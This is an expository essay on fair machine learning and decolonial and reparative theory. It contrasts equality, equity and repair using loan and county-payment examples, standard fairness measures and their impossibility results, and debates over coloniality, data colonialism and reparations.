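# Decolonial and Reparative Approaches to Machine Learning: Equality, Equity and the Remedy of Historical Injustice

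## Equality, equity and repair as aims for a machine learning system

Machine learning derives decision rules from past cases instead of having people write them by hand. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, employers use it to sort job applications, and courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Researchers in fair machine learning ask whether these systems treat social groups fairly, and most of their measures compare how the groups fare now. Decolonial and reparative writers think this leaves out history. The records these systems learn from come from societies that colonised, enslaved or discriminated against some of the groups, so a system that treats everyone equally today can perpetuate past wrongs. These writers think the system should help to repair those wrongs.

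A bank that wants such a system starts with records of its old loans, which include facts about each borrower, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training program adjusts the model until its predictions closely match those outcomes, and developers then check it against old loans held out of training. When someone new applies, the model uses the same kinds of facts to produce a score, in effect an estimate of how often similar people repaid in the past, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that this process is circular, because decisions based on a model change the world that supplies the next round of data. For instance, when the bank turns down an applicant, it gets no data on whether she would have repaid.

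### Three reasons to help one applicant

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) describes an imaginary man called Darnell who wants a loan to buy a house. Employers who see his Black-sounding name seldom call him for interview, and when they do, they are less likely to hire him than a white applicant with similar qualifications. So he earns less than he otherwise would. Suppose, to add a detail to this example, that the bank requires an income of $50,000 and Darnell earns $47,000.

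Equality means giving each person or group the same treatment or the same rate of outcomes. Under equal treatment, Darnell has a claim to the same cut-off as everyone else. This gives the bank a reason to lend to him if it has been quietly approving white applicants at $47,000, but not if it holds everyone to $50,000. Equal outcome rates would require the bank to approve Black and white applicants in the same proportion, which might or might not get Darnell a loan.

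Equity means giving more to people who face greater obstacles, whatever caused them, so that they can reach the same position as others. Darnell's low salary keeps him from buying a house, and that is reason enough to consider his record of paying rent, for example, or to accept a smaller deposit. Treating people differently is only a means to equity. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the term "difference awareness" for a language model's capacity to take relevant group differences into account, but a system can do that and still leave people as far apart as before. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) makes the general point that equity is judged by whether unjust gaps in outcomes shrink. Suk adds that systems that tailor their decisions to each person usually aim for the best average result, which may widen a gap as easily as narrow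 it.

Repair, or reparation, means giving something to people because someone wronged them or those they descend from. On this view the reason to help Darnell is that employers discriminated against him and the missing $3,000 is part of the damage. (Whether a bank should answer for what employers did is a further question.)

Equity and repair can be reasons to help different applicants. Suppose a second applicant also earns $47,000, because of an illness that was nobody's fault. She has the same claim as Darnell under equity, but no claim to repair. A third applicant earns $90,000, and fifty years ago a bank refused his grandparents a mortgage because of their race. He may have a claim to repair, but he faces no obstacle that would count under equity. Equal treatment means applying the same cut-off to all three.

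People often conflate equity and repair. *Statistical Equity* (Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter, 2020) starts with obstacles and within a few lines turns to compensating historically disadvantaged groups. The measure it proposes adds past and new outcome rates and equalises the totals. Other papers focus explicitly on repair. *Algorithmic reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2022) proposes building, changing or abandoning algorithms to redress structural injustice, and *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) would replace fairness with repair altogether.

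### The standard measures

The usual fairness measures are all forms of equality, but they equalise different things. In the notation used here, G is an applicant's group, A or B. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if not, and S is the score. P(E | C) is the probability of E among people who meet condition C.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model predicts, here the share who would repay:

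p = P(Y = 1 | G)

Statistical parity, which some authors call demographic parity or independence, holds when both groups receive loans at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and holds when they have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their stricter version, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of a loan in either group.

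Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. If a score of 0.7 goes with a 70% repayment rate in group A, it should do so in group B as well, and likewise for every other score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

A hypothetical case shows how equal opportunity and parity can conflict. Two groups have 100 loan applicants each, of whom 30 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. If a bank could predict repayment perfectly and approved only those applicants, everyone who would repay would get a loan, so equal opportunity would hold. But the approval rates would be 30% and 60%, so parity would fail. If the bank instead required parity, it could approve the 45 applicants in each group who were most likely to repay.

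| | Perfect predictor, A | Perfect predictor, B | Parity, A | Parity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 30 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Borrowers who repay | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Borrowers who default | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Parity therefore leads to 15 defaults in group A and denies loans to 15 people in group B who would have repaid them. It also violates equal opportunity, because an applicant who would repay has a 100% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 75% chance in group B.

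Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that parity rules out the perfect predictor, because they find it hard to call a prediction discriminatory when it matches what happens. They also note that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Binns (2017) observes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that if men reoffend more often than women, equalising the rate at which a system predicts reoffending could keep women in prison longer even though they are less dangerous.

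Fairness criteria can substantially reduce a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to model a lender who profits from anyone with less than an 18% chance of default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under parity. But under the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time getting loans than their white or Asian counterparts.

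### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model generally cannot have both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. Equal error rates here means that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would default. A scoring method can meet these conditions and be calibrated only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even approximate fairness requires data that come close to one of these two exceptions.

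The perfect predictor above escapes because it is perfect. A more realistic bank makes mistakes. Let it approve 32 people in group A, of whom 24 repay, and 64 in group B, of whom 48 repay. Approval carries the same meaning in both groups, since three quarters of the borrowers repay. Equal opportunity holds too, because 24 out of 30 and 48 out of 60 are both 80%. But the bank has lent to 8 of the 70 would-be defaulters in A, about 11%, and to 16 of the 40 in B, which is 40%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that forces this:

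FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, PPV is the share of approved borrowers who repay, and FNR is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank refuses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p, the share of applicants who would repay, differs, then FPR must differ too, however the system is engineered.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, and Chouldechova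 shows that when reoffending rates differ in this way, labels that predict equally well for both groups must have unequal error rates.

Parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a lender can satisfy both only if base rates are equal or decisions are random. In their invented mortgage data, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers (33%) repaid on time, against 200 of 2,000 young workers (10%). Their first worked model satisfies both measures, but it approves 30% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones in each group, which is no better than choosing at random. They advise anyone who relies on parity to examine the base rates first.

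### Does it matter why the base rates differ?

Every formula so far takes the base rate as given. In the mortgage data of Bargh and colleagues, the gap comes from age, because young workers have less money and less secure jobs. Many of them will be experienced workers in fifteen years, and few people would say that anyone has wronged them. If the gap between 30 and 60 came instead from decades in which employers refused to hire members of group A for well-paid jobs, the arithmetic would be the same. The perfect predictor would still approve 30 and 60, and parity would still add 15 bad loans and forgo 15 good ones.

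The measures miss this because they use only the statistics linking group, outcome and score. Hardt and colleagues construct two worlds in which those statistics are identical. In one, a fair score would use only a person's financial record, but a lender can predict better by adding group membership, or a stand-in for it such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, wealth alone determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. The most accurate score calls for quite different moral judgements in the two worlds, but no test built on group, outcome and score can distinguish them, however much data of the same kind is added. Suk makes the same point about associations in general, which can reveal that a gap exists but cannot explain it "even with unlimited data". Finding the cause requires knowledge from outside the dataset, which for old wrongs means historical knowledge.

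Part of the problem may be inaccurate records. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses a lender whose files show women repaying less often than men. Perhaps lenders let men pay late but did not allow women to do the same. If so, the files are wrong about women, and correcting them would make the model both fairer and more accurate. But if women repay less often because they are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, the files are accurate and cleaning them would achieve nothing.

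Historical bias is bias that remains in accurate data because injustice shaped the world the data describe. Suresh and Guttag define it slightly more broadly, as any mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should encode, and stress that it persists despite perfect measurement and sampling. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Results that were 5% women would have been accurate, but someone would still have had to decide whether to show them. Hellman expects the problem to grow in relative importance, because better data collection reduces errors in the records but does not undo the effects of injustice on people's actual income, health and education.

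How we interpret a gap between groups depends on assumptions that the data cannot test. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) name two in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the records capture people's real abilities, while "We're all equal" assumes that the groups have similar abilities whatever the records show. Neither assumption fits historical bias well, because adults in different groups do differ in ability, and the way others treated them may be the reason. Hertweck and colleagues therefore separate the potential people are born with from the abilities they develop, and ask whether a lender should enforce parity exactly when injustice has turned equal potential into unequal ability.

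They reject this rule, though it is attractive. Part of the difficulty is deciding which gaps are unjust. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether anyone is wronged when parents in one culture read more bedtime stories to their children and the children do better as a result. But they reject the rule even where the injustice is plain, using two counterexamples to argue that the injustice does not settle whether parity is the right response.

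The case of 30 and 60 suggests why. If discrimination caused the whole gap, group A may have a strong claim to a remedy. Parity would provide it by giving 15 loans to people who will default and denying loans to 15 people in group B who may have had no part in the discrimination. Help with deposits or cheaper credit could also meet the claim, and cheaper credit might raise the number who repay, because a base rate depends partly on the terms of the loan. Binns reaches a similarly limited conclusion about COMPAS, that any judgement of fairness should consider the historical reasons for unequal base rates, though those reasons may not determine which measure is right.

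Philosophers and decolonial theorists have argued over what should be done about such a history. Some of the practical evidence comes from computer scientists, who have written equity into formulas and tested them on data. Others have simulated repair in mortgage lending, with results that depend heavily on the assumptions. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes a national correction of waiting times for kidney transplants, case studies of community data projects, records of AI incidents, and court rulings on when a remedy may take account of race or group.

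## Arguments from decolonial theory

Decolonial theory is a body of work, much of it by Latin American scholars, on the legacy of European colonial rule. Its central idea is coloniality, the patterns of power, labour and knowledge that began under colonial rule and persisted after it ended. If the theory is right, this history produced both the groups that fairness researchers compare and many of the gaps they find between them.

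### Colonial rule and coloniality

The idea comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, whose *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007) uses "colonialism" for formal political rule by European societies over others. That rule has mostly ended, first in the Americas and then, after the Second World War, in Asia and Africa. But Quijano observes that the people who fare worst in today's distribution of work and resources mostly belong to the "races" and "nations" into which the colonisers sorted the peoples they conquered.

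Quijano explains this by the way colonial powers organised labour. They used race to decide who would work for wages, who would farm or trade independently, and who would be a slave or a serf. Over time people came to see these categories as natural, and the ranking survived after the colonial governments left. He doesn't think coloniality accounts for all exploitation. His argument is a broad historical one, and he doesn't try to measure how much of present inequality coloniality caused.

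Quijano's account challenges the standard fairness measures. Parity, equal opportunity and calibration all treat an applicant's group, G, as a fact about her, like her age, whereas on his account the colonisers created such groups. A lender can't solve the problem by deleting G, since the gap in repayment would remain and nobody could see it. But whoever chooses the groups to compare is relying on categories that some earlier authority created, often for its own purposes.

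### Whose knowledge counts as universal

Quijano thinks colonial rule shaped knowledge as well as labour. The colonisers took local knowledge they found useful, such as how to mine and farm, and suppressed the ways conquered peoples produced and recorded knowledge. Later they taught European learning to a few of the conquered to recruit them into colonial institutions, and European culture became attractive because it gave access to power.

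He also blames a picture of knowledge in European philosophy, in which a lone thinking subject studies an object outside himself. Europeans cast themselves as the subjects and everyone else as objects. His example is anthropology, in which Western scholars studied other cultures, but studies of Western culture hardly existed except as parodies, like the one about the rituals of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards). He concludes that Europe passed off one people's view of the world as reason itself.

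In *Epistemic Disobedience, Independent Thought and De-Colonial Freedom*, the semiotician Walter Mignolo (2009) shifts attention from what people know to who produces the knowledge. He borrows the phrase "hubris of the zero point" from the Colombian philosopher Santiago Castro-Gómez for the belief that a scholar can observe the world from no particular position, and from there classify other people and decide what is good for them. He sarcastically sums up how scholarship is ranked: "the first world has knowledge, the third world has culture". Sociologists regard work written in Bengali or Akan as local sociology, and its author needs a translation into English, French or German to join the main debate. Mignolo says that sociology written in English is just as local, but nobody has to translate it into Akan.

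Walter Mignolo argues that adding non-Western examples to existing disciplines is not enough, because the same people would still set the terms of the conversation. He calls for "de-linking", which means refusing those terms. He distinguishes this from de-westernisation, in which non-Western countries stop taking orders from Western institutions but still compete in the capitalist economy. By this standard, a country that built its own AI industry to rival Silicon Valley would have de-westernised its technology without decolonising it.

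A credit score looks much like a view from the zero point, because a number such as 0.7 doesn't show who decided what to predict or whose records they used. Still, knowing who produced a claim doesn't show whether it is true. The proof that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict holds in Lima as well as in New York. Mignolo's questions have more force when applied to choices that developers can't settle by proof, such as what to predict and which groups to compare.

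### Three forms of algorithmic coloniality

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) brought these ideas into AI research. Mohamed is a scientist at Google DeepMind, and so writes from inside what the paper calls a metropole, a centre of power whose decisions shape life at the periphery. The paper distinguishes territorial decolonisation, which ends colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which tries to undo colonial patterns in economics, language, culture and thought, and it focuses on the structural kind. It uses "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms carry these patterns into the distribution of resources, political behaviour and existing discrimination, and it describes three forms of it.

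"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses the term "algorithmic oppression" for automated systems that extend the subordination of one social group and the privileges of another. Its examples include hate-speech detectors that labelled the everyday language of Black and queer people "toxic". The paper argues that researchers should connect such cases with similar ones in other countries, and with the history that first ranked these groups, instead of treating each as a separate technical fault.

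Algorithmic exploitation means that companies and institutions take unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed and tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Researchers call this practice "ethics dumping". Mohamed and colleagues also discuss the people who label training data for very low pay, many of them in former colonies, though they acknowledge that this work also provides income and flexibility.

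Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows between countries, because they did not think it represented their interests. Mohamed and colleagues take this as a sign that richer countries write the rules and expect others to adopt them.

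It is unclear how much colonial history explains these cases. Cambridge Analytica might have gone to any country with weak privacy law, though history may help to explain why the law was weak in the countries it chose. History is also relevant to the paper's question of why the company's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies. The Osaka case is more ambiguous, since three large states rejected a deal they considered bad. The paper claims only that these inequalities can be placed in a colonial context, which is a weaker claim than that colonialism caused them. It also warns that talk of metropoles and peripheries can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest", and that theorists may end up speaking for the oppressed.

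### What the theory asks of developers

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. The first is a critical technical practice, a term from Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that people who build AI should continually examine the assumptions in their own work. For a developer, this means asking political questions during design, when the answers can still change the system, as well as in an impact assessment afterwards. The paper describes an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care based on their medical spending. It turned away Black patients more often than white ones, including patients who needed the care. A developer following Agre's approach would have asked early on whether spending measures need, and for whom it does not. Developers can also use machine learning to examine institutions. Researchers cited in the paper used it to study how deaths and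 psychiatric readmissions varied with race, gender and type of insurance.

In reciprocal engagement, or reverse pedagogy, developers learn from people at the periphery. Historians have found that people in the colonising countries also learned from colonised peoples, whose revolts and activism changed opinion there. Developers would talk with affected communities, involve them in design through methods such as citizens' juries, and write down what a dataset contains and leaves out. Developers of one toxicity scorer documented its limitations after affected users exposed them, and improved later releases. This is the paper's most concrete example of success, and it concerns the same kind of fault as the paper's example of oppression.

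The last tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", which the authors define as groups held together by friendship and solidarity as well as shared interests. They think developers often act as benefactors who decide what other people need. Developers following this tactic would support grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives or the Deep Learning Indaba. They would also share ownership of a system with the people it is aimed at, and give those people ways to challenge or reverse its decisions.

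The three tactics concern who takes part and who decides. A bank following them would ask people like Darnell, the applicant who earns $47,000 because employers discriminated against him, what should count as a good credit record, and would give them a way to contest the answer. It would still have to decide whether to lend to him. The authors acknowledge that the tactics do not add up to a conclusive method. A bank could adopt all three for a year without its loans changing the gap between groups.

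### When equal treatment means assimilation

Some writers object to equal treatment of Indigenous peoples even when it works as intended. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the Canadian sociologist Zajko (2020) starts from large gaps between Indigenous and other Canadians in schooling, health care, child poverty and foster care. He attributes these gaps to settler colonialism, a social order in which newcomers take land, keep control of it and try to eliminate the peoples who were there before. He thinks AI researchers, who would probably see the gaps as bias and try to reduce it, would miss this cause. An algorithm might stop an employer from rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity, but he considers such discrimination a relatively minor part of what sustains the inequality.

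Suppose a Canadian province used a model to help decide which children to take into care. If the model applied the same rule to every family and had equal error rates for Indigenous and other children, it would be fair by the usual measures. The province would still be assuming that it should make decisions about Indigenous children, and that its idea of a good home is right for everybody. Zajko argues that treating everyone the same, as Canadian citizens with equal rights and opportunities, "amounts to a form of assimilation". He points out that Canada's official goal is reconciliation, and that more radical scholars want decolonisation. Both require the state to recognise Indigenous peoples as distinct.

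Zajko's argument rests on the political claim that Indigenous peoples, besides being disadvantaged, are communities with a right to govern themselves. Someone who rejects that claim won't see a common rule as assimilation. For the same reason, the argument doesn't automatically apply to other groups. Zajko contrasts it with the case for social integration and similar treatment made in work on racial segregation in the United States, and he concludes that no fairness algorithm will suit every history. He also doesn't think there is a technical fix for lost land and culture. Instead, he asks what AI systems would look like if people designed them to support Indigenous sovereignty.

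Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) gives a more general account of what decolonising AI would involve. Mollema takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe and uses it to mean taking down borders that AI creates or reinforces. One such border is the filter bubble, which forms when a system sorts people by preference into separate digital communities. Mollema wants to open up the design, production and use of AI, and the ecologies it depends on, beyond the limits of Western universalism.

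This is hard to reconcile with Zajko's argument. An Indigenous nation that controls its own data may want to deny outsiders access, which means putting up a border. The two positions are compatible only if by borders Mollema means those that the powerful impose on others, so that a nation may still draw its own.

### Too little or too much

Tuck and Yang argue in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation means giving land back to Indigenous peoples and restoring their ways of life. They object to using the word for other reforms, such as changes to schools or research methods, because settlers can then feel relieved of guilt without giving anything up. The same objection applies to an AI company that "decolonises" its training data while its offices and data centres stand on land that an Indigenous nation claims.

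One reply is that nobody intended structural decolonisation to replace the territorial kind. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish the two, and Vizcaíno (2021) insists that decolonising knowledge has not superseded the decolonisation of politics and the economy. This seems right as an account of what the theorists believe, but it doesn't address the practical worry that a company will usually find it cheaper to revise a dataset than to return land, and can call both "decolonisation". Mollema similarly fears that decolonisation will become a "new suit" for progressive reforms and reinforce the injustices it was supposed to end.

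The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that decolonial theorists apply the word "decolonisation" too broadly. He accepts it for a colony becoming self-governing but objects to extending it to culture and ideas, because former colonies then seem obliged to give up any language, institution or philosophy with a colonial past. He argues that this denies the agency of Africans, who took up modern ideas, debated them and changed them for their own purposes. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat those ideas as European property.

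Táíwò's objection is stronger against Mignolo, who wants to de-link from the Western idea of modernity, than against Quijano, who doubts that criticism of European reason should simply negate all its categories. Quijano says that colonial power spoiled "the liberating promises of modernity", and he wants people to be free to choose between cultural traditions. Mohamed and colleagues likewise include a version of decolonisation that keeps existing knowledge and adds to it, and they speak well of "creole technologies", which people adapt to local conditions in original ways. On Táíwò's argument, a clinic in Lagos that adopts an American diagnostic model because it works well on the clinic's patients has no reason to apologise for the model's origin.

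### Data colonialism

Coloniality refers to old colonial patterns that persist. The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further and argue that a new round of colonial seizure is under way, which they call data colonialism. In their account, companies take data from human life on a vast scale, continuing the colonial seizure of land, resources and labour.

Couldry and Mejias use the term "data colonialism" literally. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they note that the researchers who first proposed the term in 2016 offered it as a metaphor for something capitalism does. Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" for the dominance of American technology companies in the Global South, above all in southern Africa, and sees it as a continuation of earlier economic imperialism. For Couldry and Mejias, data colonialism can occur wherever people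 live, in Ohio as much as in Kenya, though they expect it to do most harm where historic colonialism has already done damage.

Their argument begins with the history of capitalism. Slavery and plantations supplied resources and management methods on which industrial capitalism grew, so an account of the present that starts with capitalism is incomplete. In their view, colonialism's methods varied but its underlying idea stayed the same: a few people claimed the world's resources and told themselves that reason or progress entitled them to do so. They find the same idea in the belief that companies must collect as much data as possible for the world to develop.

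Critics had already objected that data collection involves no physical violence. Couldry and Mejias agree that violence plays a smaller part, but reply that colonial powers also came to rely on gentler methods, such as legal categories and "scientific" record-keeping. This reply is only partly convincing, because colonial administrators could rule through paperwork after an army had usually established control, whereas Facebook did not depend on military force to gain users in Ohio.

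The language of colonialism has since spread beyond universities. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV warns of colonialism in another form, as Christian Today's *Pope warns of digital neocolonialism* reports. According to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026), he accuses powerful states as well as corporations of extracting data on people's health and behaviour, and compares these data to rare earths. These data feed predictive systems that help determine who gets credit, work or medical treatment. He asks for familiar safeguards: algorithms that affect public life should be transparent, open to challenge and subject to independent oversight.

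The historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, doubts that describing data collection as colonialism explains much. Couldry and Mejias compare clicking "accept" on terms and conditions with the Requerimiento, a proclamation in which Spanish conquerors told Indigenous people, in a language they did not understand, to submit or face dispossession and enslavement. Slobodian thinks the comparison is strained because people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people never see their data being harvested and need someone else to point it out.

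Slobodian also thinks the analogy gets empires wrong. Empires ruled through local middlemen, called compradors, and traded as well as took, though on unequal terms. They were seldom an all-powerful centre plundering helpless subjects. Technology companies likewise give their users real pleasures in return for data, and more than half of Americans have money in the companies' shares, directly or through pensions and funds. Slobodian suggests the term "digital creoles" for people in the Global North who are exploited for their data but also profit from its collection.

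Slobodian proposes speaking of states and classes instead of colonialism. If this were colonialism, the historical remedy would be national independence, and he mentions Brazil's efforts to build its own data centres and make the social network X obey its laws. But many critics agree with Quijano that formal independence changed too little, and they do not want to copy China's control of its own internet. Slobodian sees more promise in the organising of gig workers and software engineers, and in proposals for trusts or cooperatives through which people would share control of data. He grants that the word "empire" can move people to act against real injustices, such as the pollution from data centres, even if it adds little to the analysis.

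Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied to Slobodian in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, published on 1 December. They read him as saying that "colonialism" can only be a loose metaphor when applied to AI, and that the AI industry is ordinary capitalism. They agree that capitalism still orders the world economy, and say they aim to trace how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage. They define colonialism by two principles, a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of an elite and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. AI companies treat almost everything that artists and writers have made as material for training language models, and their infrastructure consumes a great deal of land and natural resources. Couldry and Mejias argue that this is enough to make a prima facie case that the appropriation is colonial.

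The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the colonial past explains anything about AI that the pursuit of profit does not. It plausibly does for data labelling, since profit explains why companies look for cheap labour, and colonial history helps explain where they find it. The concept of data colonialism adds much less in the case of an American with a smartphone and a pension fund, and Slobodian's point about share ownership counts directly against the principle that an elite gets the benefit. The chapter *Critiques of Data Colonialism* raises a related concern, that the concept obscures the difference between Western consumers and data workers in post-colonial countries. Couldry and Mejias define it broadly enough to cover both groups, which makes the definition less informative about each.

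### Why decolonisation and reparations are different projects

The legal scholar Tendayi Achiume, a former UN special rapporteur on racism, distinguishes reparations from decolonisation. Her article *Race, Reparations, and International Law* (2025), discussed in Saito's *Reparations And Decolonization* (2026), calls them "distinct paradigms and projects that cannot be collapsed into one another". But she also says that reparations require decolonisation.

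Achiume's reason is that under international law a state ordinarily owes reparation only when it has broken the law, and much of what the colonial powers did was legal at the time because law and colonialism shaped each other. Britain relied on this in 2022, when it told the UN Human Rights Council that it had no obligation to make reparation for the slave trade and colonialism. Philosophers also dispute whether a lawful act from long ago can create a duty today. Achiume further argues that race is a structure that continues to produce injustice, so a remedy for past harm fails if it leaves that structure in place. She thinks legal claims are still useful because they can interrupt this process, but she sees the larger task as building a different international order.

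Achiume writes about states, but her distinction between repair and decolonisation also separates two sets of demands on an AI system. To meet a demand for repair, a lender has to identify a wrong, the people who suffered it or inherited its effects, and what would remedy it. The man who earns $90,000, and whose grandparents could not get a mortgage because of their race, may have a claim of this kind. Demands for decolonisation concern who decided that the system should predict repayment, who controls the records, and whether the people it scores can change the system or refuse it. Meeting them would give the man a say in how the bank judges people, but would not entitle him to a particular sum of money.

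Compensation for past harm and a transfer of control can each happen without the other. An Indigenous nation could win control of its health data, as some Māori projects aim to do, but receive nothing for researchers' past misuse of it. An AI company could compensate data labellers it had underpaid but keep setting their wages as before. If Achiume is right, that settlement would not last, because the company would be free to underpay the next people it hired.

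## Arguments about whether past wrongs create present duties

Anyone who asks for repair assumes that a wrong can create duties that remain after the people who did it and the people who suffered it have died. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in relation to slavery in the United States and the land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples. Some think justice should be based mainly on how people are doing now.

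A hypothetical case shows how the positions differ. In 1955, a county seized two farms of equal value from Black families and paid nothing for them. The county now has $60,000 to give to some or all of four residents. Ana and Ben each earn $20,000 a year, while Carla and Dev each earn $120,000. One farm belonged to Ana's grandparents and the other to Carla's. Ben's family lost its savings in a flood that was nobody's fault, and Dev's family never lost anything.

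| | Income | Did the county take the family's farm? | Equal shares | Equity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | Yes | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Ben | $20,000 | No | $15,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Carla | $120,000 | Yes | $15,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Dev | $120,000 | No | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |

Ben and Carla receive different sums under equity than under repair, but the reason for the payment matters even for Ana, who receives the same sum under both. If the county gives her $30,000 because she is poor, it still hasn't paid for the farm, since it gave Ben the same amount and never took anything from him. And if she found a job paying $120,000 next year, she would lose her claim under equity but keep her claim to repair.

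### The three arguments

The argument for equal treatment regardless of history runs roughly like this:

1. A public body should treat people differently only if they differ in some way that bears on its decision.
2. What happened to their grandparents does not bear on it.
3. So the county should apply the same rule to all four.

The second premise is the weak point. A family's history has no bearing on who may borrow a library book, but it is hard to see how a farm the county never paid for could be irrelevant to what the county owes people. Saito notes that opponents of reparations also argue that race-conscious remedies are themselves racist. However courts rule on that, the county could avoid the problem by checking the title deeds and paying the heirs of whoever owned the farms.

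A better defence of equal treatment is that people can recover from a wrong by their own efforts once they have equal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, by Bernard Boxill and J. Angelo Corlett, discusses Robert Fullinwider's version of this argument. He holds that the legacy of slavery would have largely or wholly faded by now if the federal government had vigorously protected Black Americans' civil and voting rights after 1865. He uses the example of European immigrants who arrived with little and worked their way up.

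Boxill and Corlett doubt the comparison with immigrants, because slavery had kept people from developing skills and habits that immigrants brought with them. White immigrants could also befriend and marry prosperous white Americans, who could still shun Black Americans no matter how well the law protected everyone's rights. Nobody can test who is right about what would have happened after 1865. But Boxill and Corlett also think the question is a distraction, because someone who recovers from an injury may still have a claim against whoever caused it.

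The argument for equity starts from need:

1. Helping someone matters more the worse off she is.
2. How she came to be badly off makes no difference to that.
3. So the county should help Ana and Ben, and help them equally.

This is the priority view, which philosophers associate mainly with Derek Parfit. Luck egalitarians instead hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. They would treat Ben differently if he had gambled his savings away, but prioritarians would not. Both views treat losses from a flood and losses from a theft alike. John Rawls describes a related "principle of redress", on which society should make up for undeserved inequalities of birth and natural talent. As Boxill and Corlett point out, "undeserved" here doesn't imply that anybody acted unjustly.

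The argument for repair depends on exactly that:

1. Whoever wrongs a person owes her reparation.
2. The debt does not lapse because the debtor refuses to pay or because the creditor dies.
3. The county wronged the two families and never paid them.
4. So it owes reparation to their heirs, Ana and Carla.

Boxill and Corlett accept that, on this view, "equality has little to do with reparations". Compensation should put people, as far as possible, where they would have been without the wrong, even if that leaves them richer or poorer than their neighbours. The county would therefore owe Carla $30,000 even while Ben struggles to pay his rent. This can seem perverse, but if Carla had lent the county that money, it could not refuse to repay her because Ben needed it more. Her wealth is at most a reason to pay Ana first if the county can't afford to pay both at once.

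### Claims that pass to heirs

Boxill defends the second premise of the argument for repair in *The Morality of Reparation* (1972), using three cases that Oxford University Press summarises for students. In the first, Dick steals Tom's bicycle, so he must return it and admit he was wrong. In the second, Dick gives the stolen bicycle to Harry, who may be blameless but must still return it. In the third, Tom has died and left the bicycle to an heir, so Harry must give it to the heir. Boxill thinks American slavery resembles the third case. According to Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), he uses inheritance to deal with the fact that the people who would receive reparations did not suffer the original wrong.

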